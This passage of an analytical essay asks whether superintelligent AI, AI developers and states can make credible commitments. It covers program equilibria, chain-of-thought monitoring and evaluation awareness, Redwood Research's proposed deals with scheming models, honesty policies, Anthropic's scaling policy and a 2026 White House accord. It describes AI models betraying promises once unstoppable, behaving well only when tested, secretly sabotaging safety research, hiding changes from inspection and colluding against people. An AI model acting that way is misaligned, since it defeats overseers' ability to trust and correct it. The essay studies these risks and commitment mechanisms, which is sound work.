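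Transfers like this can endanger the side that makes them. Powell (2006) counts disputes over assets that affect future bargaining, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis, as a commitment problem that can lead to war, because whoever gets the asset can demand more next time. B also faces a risk, because the fortress protects B only until A builds weapons that can destroy the fortress. If B expects A to keep growing, it would do better to ask for joint control of those weapons.

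## Could a superintelligent AI bind itself to people?

A superintelligence that still needed people could gain by binding itself to leave them a share, but only if they believed it would keep to that limit. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would have no good reason to believe it.

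### A promise that earns nothing

Their argument concerns an AI that cares nothing for people but is still weak enough for them to shut down. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. The AI agrees, but once it is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it for breaking its promise.

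A deal between humanity and a superintelligent AI resembles the loan, with humanity as the lender. In one scenario, both sides badly want a deal because a reckless developer is two months away from building a second superintelligence that would destroy them both. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to suppose that the first AI could bind itself, but they think this wouldn't help, because people can't distinguish an AI that has done so from one that is lying or is mistaken about what it will do later.

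They compare people to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to him and a broken one is worth nothing, so he should buy only if he is at least 80% sure the car works. The salesman's word can't make him that sure. They expect most AIs to resemble a salesman who brings out good cars for mechanics and broken ones for everyone else.

*Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter page on the same site, concludes that an AI gains nothing by being a dealkeeper if people treat dealkeepers and betrayers alike. Keeping promises doesn't help the AI if people refuse to release either kind, and if they are desperate enough to release both, it does better by breaking its promise later. People therefore need to be able to tell the two apart and be willing to refuse release. But a laboratory with a rival two months behind it might release whatever AI it had.

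How good would the check have to be? Suppose, for illustration, that an AI can choose which kind to become. If people release it, it ends up with 90% of the universe by keeping its promise and 100% by breaking it. If they catch it planning to cheat, it gets nothing. When the check catches a share c of betrayers and never rejects a dealkeeper, keeping the promise pays if

90 ≥ 100(1 − c),

so c needs to be only 10%. People who ask for little can make honesty pay with a rather poor check.

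The same check would be a bad reason to trust an AI whose character was already fixed. If half of all AIs were betrayers, 47% of those that passed would still be betrayers. To bring this below one in six, the highest share that the lender in the loan example would accept, the check would have to catch more than 80% of betrayers. The calculation also assumes that an AI can't predict whether it will pass. An AI that could predict this would cheat whenever it knew the check would miss it.

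A long record of kept promises wouldn't prove that a superintelligent AI would keep its word once people could no longer shut it down. Suppose people hand over power in ten steps and could still shut the AI down after any of the first nine. An AI that planned to betray them after the tenth step would behave well through the first nine, just as an AI that meant to keep the deal would.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely that an AI would keep its word out of something like honour. In their view, people evolved a dislike of cheating because it was easier for natural selection to produce than a careful calculation of when reputation matters. An AI would share this dislike only if its training happened to produce the same shortcut. They grant that a weaker AI trained to talk like an honourable person may keep its deals, but they expect this to fail as it becomes superintelligent, and they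 think of the later system as a different person. With some caution, they compare it to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at age four.

A promise can survive a change of person if somebody else can enforce it. The English debts of the 1690s outlasted the ministers who contracted them because the lenders' allies could still block a default. Nobody could enforce a promise against the mature AI. The prediction about honour is harder to judge, since nobody has yet observed a system making that transition.

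Instead of just giving its word, the AI could destroy one of its options or hand over a hostage, and people might be able to check that it had done so without understanding its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to design robust safeguards is clever enough to leave a way around them. This is convincing for complicated safeguards that the AI designs, but less so for a simple one that people design, such as keeping control of the only factory that makes the AI's chips. That safeguard would last only until the AI could build another factory.

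### Programs that can read each other

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that two superintelligences could solve this problem between themselves by a method unavailable to kings or parliaments. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) pointed out that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. One program can therefore read another's code before deciding how to treat it, while a lender has no such way to check a king's resolve.

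The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners can each stay silent or inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Informing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so both inform and serve three years instead of two.

Now suppose each prisoner sends a program to decide for him, and each program can read the other's code first. One prisoner sends a program that stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of it and informs otherwise. The other prisoner does best to send the same program, because he will then serve two years instead of at least three with any other program. The two programs are in a program equilibrium, meaning neither prisoner can gain by replacing his own.

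Exact copying is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one program. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the two programs are no longer identical, so they inform on each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will stay silent when playing against it. If it finds one, it stays silent too, and otherwise it informs. As long as its logic is sound, nobody can exploit it, because it never stays silent when the other program informs.

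Each FairBot's choice depends on the other's, so it isn't obvious what two of them will do when they meet. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, provides the answer. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the claim that both FairBots stay silent.

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Each FairBot can then find a proof that the other will stay silent, so it stays silent too. P is therefore true.
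3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry out the same reasoning. It thus proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The FairBots find this proof and stay silent.

The same reasoning doesn't lead FairBots to inform on each other, because each looks only for a proof that the other will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if written in different programming languages. A practical version would search only proofs up to a certain length, which works if the limit is high.

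A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. Two programs that always ran each other would never finish. But suppose each program has a 1% chance of staying silent without running the other, and otherwise runs the other and copies what it does. The chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that stays silent, and all the earlier ones copy it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs of this kind. They are less brittle than programs that require an exact copy, because they respond the same way to any two opponents that act the same.

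In the loan example, the ruler could send a program that repays, and the lender could read it before lending. This is Schelling's recipe of binding oneself irreversibly and in plain view, so it has the same requirements. The lender must see the program that will make the decision. Nobody may change it between the reading and the repayment, since a proof about the old program doesn't cover a new one that the ruler installs once he has the 10. The lender must also be able to work out what the program will do. This is harder for an AI model, which contains billions of numbers and faces situations that nobody has listed, than for FairBot, which is a few lines long and plays a game with two options.

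People who can't read the AI's program may also have little to offer in return. Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot flawed because it cooperates with a program that would cooperate with anyone. They designed PrudentBot to also require a proof that the other program would inform on one that always informs. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it informs on programs that cooperate with everyone. People who would release any AI, because they can't tell which ones will keep their promises, are in the same position as a program that cooperates with everyone.

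### How does an AI system differ from a state?

Lenders have trusted states without seeing inside a ruler's mind, because the limits on a ruler depend mainly on other people. Ministers could refuse a king's orders, members of Parliament could refuse him taxes, and captains could desert him.

An AI system has no such factions unless somebody builds them in. A thousand copies of one model would tend to decide alike, like a thousand chambers controlled by the same party. Systems from different developers might act as real veto points if they didn't make a deal with each other. Today, the people who run data centres and supply chips can refuse an AI, much as Spinoza's ministers could refuse a king, but they would lose that veto if machines took over their work.

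Outside creditors restrain a state that expects to borrow again. An AI faces a similar restraint for as long as it needs chips, electricity or labour that others can withhold.

An AI need not die as kings do, but it isn't necessarily patient. Developers now replace their models within months, so an AI may plan less far ahead than most kings did, and it may not care about its successor as a king cared about his son.

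Copying makes hostages less useful. John Marshal told King Stephen, who held his son hostage, that he could make more sons. An AI with a hidden backup could give up the original and lose nothing. A limit on an AI also has to hold for every copy. But copying also lets people test an AI in thousands of trial situations, which lenders could not do with a king.

An AI may also be able to rewrite itself to remove its own wish to default. This would go beyond the private resolutions that Elster excluded from self-binding, since others could in principle inspect the change. But an AI that can rewrite itself once may be able to do so again. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä adds that an AI could secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself completely readable. For example, it might leave instructions with another program that nobody thinks to inspect.

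The greatest potential advantage of AI systems over kings is that people can look inside them. A developer has every number in its model, whereas nobody could inspect Charles I's mind. But having the numbers doesn't mean understanding them. Leskelä notes that researchers have a map of the connections between a certain worm's neurons, of which there are only 302, and still can't explain most of what the worm does. Leskelä also doubts that dividing a mind into separate modules would make it trustworthy, because a capable agent could probably use innocent-looking modules for underhand purposes.

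### What can people check in late 2026?

Developers still rely heavily on watching what an AI does and reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They typically have one advanced AI monitor another in this way, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

These methods are becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training improves the first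 ability, and later training by reward can improve the second. Both are imperfect measures, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. This makes a model's promises harder to check, because a betrayer that suspects a test has the same reason to behave well as a dealkeeper.

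A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't show that it behaves differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own review of Mythos 5.2. Using tools for examining the model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the test transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

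OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which, surprisingly, models that were especially prone to reasoning about the tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Tests therefore provide evidence about how today's models behave in ordinary work. They provide much less evidence about whether an AI would honor a promise that it has to keep only once, after people have lost the ability to stop it, since nobody can observe a real case in advance.

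Researchers therefore also try to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

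Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. That has proved difficult, while translating activity into text is going better, and the team now concentrates on research that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

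More hopefully, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this important work but doesn't think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. A lender who knew each neuron's job still couldn't tell from that what the whole system would do years later, when it had become far more capable. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and it may well catch an AI that misbehaves now, but trusting a superintelligence's promise would require predicting what a system that doesn't yet exist will do.

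### Limits installed by a maker

Current AI models have limits on their behaviour, but their developers chose those limits. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but reserves firm rules for some especially serious cases. When its aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Another clause, quoted by cheema, calls for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

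Claude's limits come from its developer, so they are not self-binding. Claude is less like Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him up, than like the rowers whose ears he filled with wax. The difference doesn't matter to people who deal with Claude, as long as the limits hold. A developer can even install limits that don't benefit the AI, so people don't have to wait for an AI that has a reason to bind itself.

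But an installed limit depends on the developer, which can rewrite it. It also depends on whether the training worked, because an AI's constitution describes how the developer wants it to behave and doesn't physically prevent anything. The 43% figure illustrates how hard it is to check whether the training worked. Letting suspicion of a test influence a choice doesn't necessarily breach the consistency clause, since the model might only have mentioned its suspicion or taken more care. But outsiders can't tell how well the training worked without knowing what effect the suspicion had.

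An installed limit could become self-binding if an AI was able to remove it and visibly chose to make it permanent instead. Anthropic puts safety first because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. An AI that accepted this reason would resemble Ulysses more than the borrowing ruler. It would want the limit because it distrusted its own later judgment, even if nobody was watching and people had nothing to offer in return. This is the most promising answer to the claim that a superintelligence gains nothing by keeping a promise, because such an AI wouldn't be keeping it for a reward. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that whatever training produces is unlikely to keep the form its makers intended as the AI becomes superintelligent. Nobody has yet shown how to settle that disagreement by experiment.

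### Promises between AI systems

If several very powerful AI systems exist at once, their ability to bind themselves to one another will also affect people. Leskelä sees large potential benefits, because AI systems that could make binding agreements might avoid the kind of arms races and wars that distrust causes between countries, and so spare people the damage.

AI systems might not be able to verify each other's commitments at first, because they may come out of training as opaque to one another as they are to people. Leskelä suggests that they might later rebuild themselves to be easier to read, if being trusted brought them enough trade. They could also jointly build an arbitrator, a much more capable system that would examine each of them and report whether it meant to keep its commitments. Because they would all watch the construction, no single system could easily bias it. The arbitrator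 would take a lot of resources to build, though, and it might need to be enormously more capable than the systems it judged. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two superintelligences gradually handing power to a third that carries out their agreement.

Better commitment also makes threats more effective, as Leskelä acknowledges, including threats between programs that can read each other. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, summarises a general result of Tennenholtz's that such programs can sustain, in a single meeting, any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure for itself, even if the outcome is very unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first prisoner sends a program that stays silent 60% of the time if the other program always stays silent, and always informs if it doesn't. The second prisoner serves 2.8 years on average if he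 complies and at least 3 if he refuses, so he complies, and the first serves an average of 1.6.

FairBot would refuse these terms, but then both prisoners would serve three years. As with Schelling's two people dividing 100, whoever binds himself first has the advantage. If rivals can read an AI, it may also be a better target for threats, like the prime minister whose letters spies could read.

Even peaceful agreements among AI systems could leave people worse off. They would make it easier for rival AIs to collude, which in Thompson's model leaves people with no alternative to turn to. Systems that might have served as veto points could agree to break a promise to people and share the gains, each confident that the others would keep to the plan. Human cartels struggle to maintain such agreements because members cheat, but AI systems that could verify one another's intentions would have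 less trouble.

People might be able to join such agreements through an intermediary. Leskelä describes a chain in which A and C can't trust each other directly, but both trust B. If people had an AI that they understood well, and it could read a more powerful system, it might tell them whether that system's promises were real. They would still need a way to check the intermediary, and an AI simple enough for people to understand might be easy for a superintelligence to fool.

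## Can AI developers and governments bind themselves?

People may gain great power through AI well before any AI system holds power of its own. A company or government that expected to control the first superintelligence would be like the ruler who wants a loan, because it would need help now from people it could later ignore. A commitment could reassure them if it was timely, visible, hard to undo and enforceable. A published statement of good intentions is timely and visible at most.

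### Promises to AI systems

A developer may want help from an AI system that doesn't share the developer's goals. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a system that secretly wants power but is too weak to seize it. The system does most of its work properly but sabotages safety research when it thinks nobody will notice. More capable models will soon replace it and will probably want different things, so its prospects are poor. Redwood Research therefore proposes paying the system to admit that it wants power, stop the sabotage and report the security flaws it has found. The developer would then learn of the danger before releasing a more capable successor.

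In this deal the AI is the lender. It has to reveal itself first, and the developer could then retrain it and pay nothing. Suppose the AI loses 10 by revealing itself and the developer promises it 30. The AI should accept only if it thinks it has more than a one in three chance of being paid.

The AI has reason to think the chance that the offer is real is much lower. As Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains, developers control what a system sees and remembers, and they routinely test it in invented situations. If 99 out of 100 such offers are tests, the developer would have to promise more than 1,000 for the AI to expect more than 10, and an offer that large would look even more like a test. By default, the AI also forgets the negotiation, while the developer keeps what it learned.

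Redwood Research suggests three remedies. Researchers should never deceive an AI about such a deal. The developer should also choose a phrase, called an honesty string, that it uses only alongside true statements and removes from everyone else's messages. Finally, it should compensate any AI that harms its own interests by helping people, especially if people had deceived it. In the example, a promise of 12 would be enough if the developer paid out on nine in ten offers carrying the phrase. An AI that trusted the compensation policy wouldn't need to judge whether an offer was real, because it would expect payment either way.

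The first remedy would limit what researchers can learn about AI systems, since they learn a lot from made-up situations. Redwood Research would give up only tests that resemble real deals. It faults an experiment on "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour, because the researchers didn't follow through even when a model confessed. It thinks better of one in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's Claude a deal for revealing its misalignment and kept the main promises, although the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude.

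The research organisation Forethought has applied these ideas in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a sample policy that a company could adopt. The company would log every use of its honesty tags, a compliance officer would report on them each quarter, and the company would keep the weights of every model it had deployed so that it could compensate those models later. Publishing such a policy early helps to make it visible to future models, which will read about it in their training data, and a company would find it hard to fake years of public argument. But the draft does not specify how the company could change the policy, and Forethought says a real policy must do so. No law protects an AI from fraud if the company drops its promise.

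A legal instrument could make the promise harder to undo. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The developer would give the foundation money earmarked for a particular AI. Most of it would stay invested until people were safe and had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This arrangement would require the AI to trust the trustees more than the developer.

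*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (June 2025) relies instead on contracts between the company and individuals whom the AIs trust. Each individual publicly recommends that AIs work for the company. In return, the company owes each of them a payment if the AIs behave as agreed, and they promise to spend it as the AIs wish. If the company doesn't pay, they can sue. This gives the company something like Schelling's right to be sued, without requiring courts to recognise AIs as legal persons. However, the individuals' promise to the AIs remains unenforceable. The scheme's author later concluded that most of its credibility would come from these people's habit of keeping promises rather than from the legal mechanism.

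Readers of the proposal objected that a company could fake the contract as easily as anything else it shows an AI. The author had no solution but thought it would be harder to fool an AI that can move freely around the internet than one whose every message the company edits. A fake video call, for example, takes more work than a fake email. But an AI with that much freedom is also harder to monitor, so the company would gain credibility but lose safety. Another reader feared that the same research would make blackmail by AIs more credible.

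An escrow account and a court could supply most of what the AI needs, if the developer pays in before the AI acts. But the AI would have trouble verifying the arrangement, because the developer controls nearly everything it sees. Even with perfect enforcement, a company could not repay an AI for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world, so these deals suit only AIs with little chance of doing so.

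### Promises to the public

Developers also ask the public to trust them with a technology they themselves describe as dangerous. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pausing development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, and no outsider could have stopped it from doing so.

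The commitment had been weaker than it looked, or, in David Law's terms, persuasive but not effective. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second extended this exception to any rival about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change the policy. He regrets that people saw it as "binding ourselves to the mast" and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

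Karnofsky's defence is that the policy would have bound Anthropic to the wrong things. The next level of safeguards would have had to stop state-backed hackers. He thought building them in time would require pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions almost as severe, and he expected rivals to carry on. The company also had a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since doing so would trigger these requirements. Danger has also been hard to establish. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced extra protections because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping people make certain weapons, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

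Yet the old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, the company would not have become as good at stopping users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work required many busy teams to cooperate, and missing a published standard would have been embarrassing. The risk of embarrassment served as a forfeit large enough to get filters built, though apparently too small to keep a company out of a race for years.

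Critics think Anthropic has paid too little attention to what it lost by changing course. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people relied on the promises Anthropic broke, and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust one another's promises. Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. But they note that the new policy still depends largely on self-reporting. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". It sets the goals, judges its own progress and in most cases decides what to leave out of the reports.

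On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. The new decision may well reduce risk, but the company can reverse it as freely as it made it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes its recent voluntary steps as ones "we hope to formalize over time". The company has already let outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. This makes its conduct more visible, but access alone does not give the evaluators power to stop a release.

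Some companies have given other people a say in the decision. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors and help elect the company's board. Under the new policy, the trust and the board must both approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that others already create. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust is therefore harder to undo than the safety policy, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause despite having the trust.

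OpenAI's limit on profits had enforcers outside the company. From 2019, the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, could have challenged the change. Instead, they negotiated conditions on safety and the nonprofit's control, then allowed the company to remove the cap. An enforcer who can hold a company to its promise can usually also release it from that promise. The public stood to gain from the cap but had no direct say in its removal.

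The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six leading technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no such enforcer. It describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies a test from American foreign investment law, which requires agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Its author, who used to negotiate such agreements, objects that the companies only "believe" they each "should" adopt the four layers, wording no government lawyer would accept because nobody could prove a company had broken it.

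The Accord's full text is a little firmer than this suggests. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it ends by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, but this wording doesn't create a penalty for breaking the commitment. 444's *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026), a Hungarian news report, points out that none of the checks involves a public authority, that the companies apparently choose their own evaluators, and that they need not publish the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which resembles Bodin's view that conscience bound a king to his contracts.

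In December the signatories agreed on deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. As of early December, neither deadline had passed.

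The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they will find it harder to judge the quality of the audit. A company that picks and pays its auditor can replace one who displeases it, and the Accord gives auditors none of the job security that English judges gained after 1688.

A company's published intention can still become binding if a legislature writes it into law. Williams and Freund report that the companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which the companies cannot undo by revising their own documents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that Illinois now requires safety audits and that Congress is considering a bill with many of the Accord's principles. The Accord's signatories said only that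 legislation might make sense over time. Congress has not yet acted, so the federal government has bound neither the companies nor itself.

Legislation may also be the only legally safe way for AI companies to bind themselves jointly. Each says it can't slow down alone, so the natural remedy is for each to promise to slow down if the others do. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. A law that applied to all of them would assure each company that the others were bound too, without a private agreement.

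### Promises between states

Governments in a race for advanced AI have no legislature above them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that they should nevertheless agree to share future power before they know which of them will lead. Similarly, two neighbours can both gain by agreeing to share the cost of a house fire, but only before they know whose house will burn.

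In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining an overwhelming advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. For such a state, a chance p of getting 10,000, and otherwise 1, is as good as a guaranteed

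10,000ᵖ

units. At even odds this is only 100, whereas an equal split would guarantee each side 5,000.

The same formula shows how the gain shrinks as a leader emerges.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to share out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
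| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 1.0 | 91 |

An equal split appeals to both sides only while the leader's chance of winning is below about 92%. Above that, the leader would want more than half, and once it is certain to win, it has no reason to share. Forethought also thinks a world with two powers would be better for everyone else, because people could compare the two systems and might be able to leave one for the other.

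The gain depends on how much each government dislikes risk. The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average and the equal split yields 5,000, so a government that simply wanted as many units as possible would gamble unless the race itself was costly or dangerous. A leader who was sure of winning would also refuse the split, even if the true odds were even.

The main objection is that the winner won't honour the deal. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements, as the United States did with the Sioux. Forethought accepts that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a state that could gain an overwhelming advantage by cheating.

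A modest risk of failure might deter a state from cheating, however. A state that cares about orders of magnitude gains little by going from 5,000 units to 10,000 and loses a lot by falling to 1. With these numbers, it would keep the deal if cheating carried more than about a 7.5% chance of ending with 1 unit. The caution that makes the deal attractive therefore also makes it easier to enforce, as long as the other side can still do serious damage. Once the other side can no longer retaliate, cheating carries no risk and the leader takes everything.

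Forethought therefore looks for ways to preserve that risk. The two states could grow at the same pace, each watching the other and responding to small breaches before either could win outright. Arms control treaties have worked partly this way. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other and had less to gain by cheating. But each state would need to see what the other is building, and a country might be able to develop the decisive technology in secret.

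AI could help states monitor and enforce a deal. AI systems might check that a state was complying without revealing its other secrets. Each state could also give AI systems control of some of its own equipment, with instructions to damage it if the state broke the deal, and let the other side inspect those systems. Or the two states could jointly build an AI-run force strong enough to punish either of them. A human force with that power would be a target for capture or corruption, but Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not.

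This reply supplies an enforcer but assumes that each state can know what the enforcing AI would do years later, under pressure. Developers can't yet predict this even for their own models. The deal is also most valuable while the outcome is uncertain, which is probably before anyone has AI systems good enough to enforce it and certainly before anyone has tested them in that role. If the states wait for reliable enforcement, one of them may by then be too far ahead to want a deal.

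Governments could start with a smaller agreement that expires. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, and Forethought thinks the review may have made the treaty possible, since the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But an expiry date gives both sides a reason to race for a stronger position before the new talks, when whoever is ahead can demand better terms. It also doesn't protect a state that loses the ability to retaliate before the agreement ends.

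Existing arrangements between the two countries are much more modest. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help keep each government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and they can set one up without trusting an AI to enforce anything. But it doesn't oblige either government to share power, and either can stop using it.
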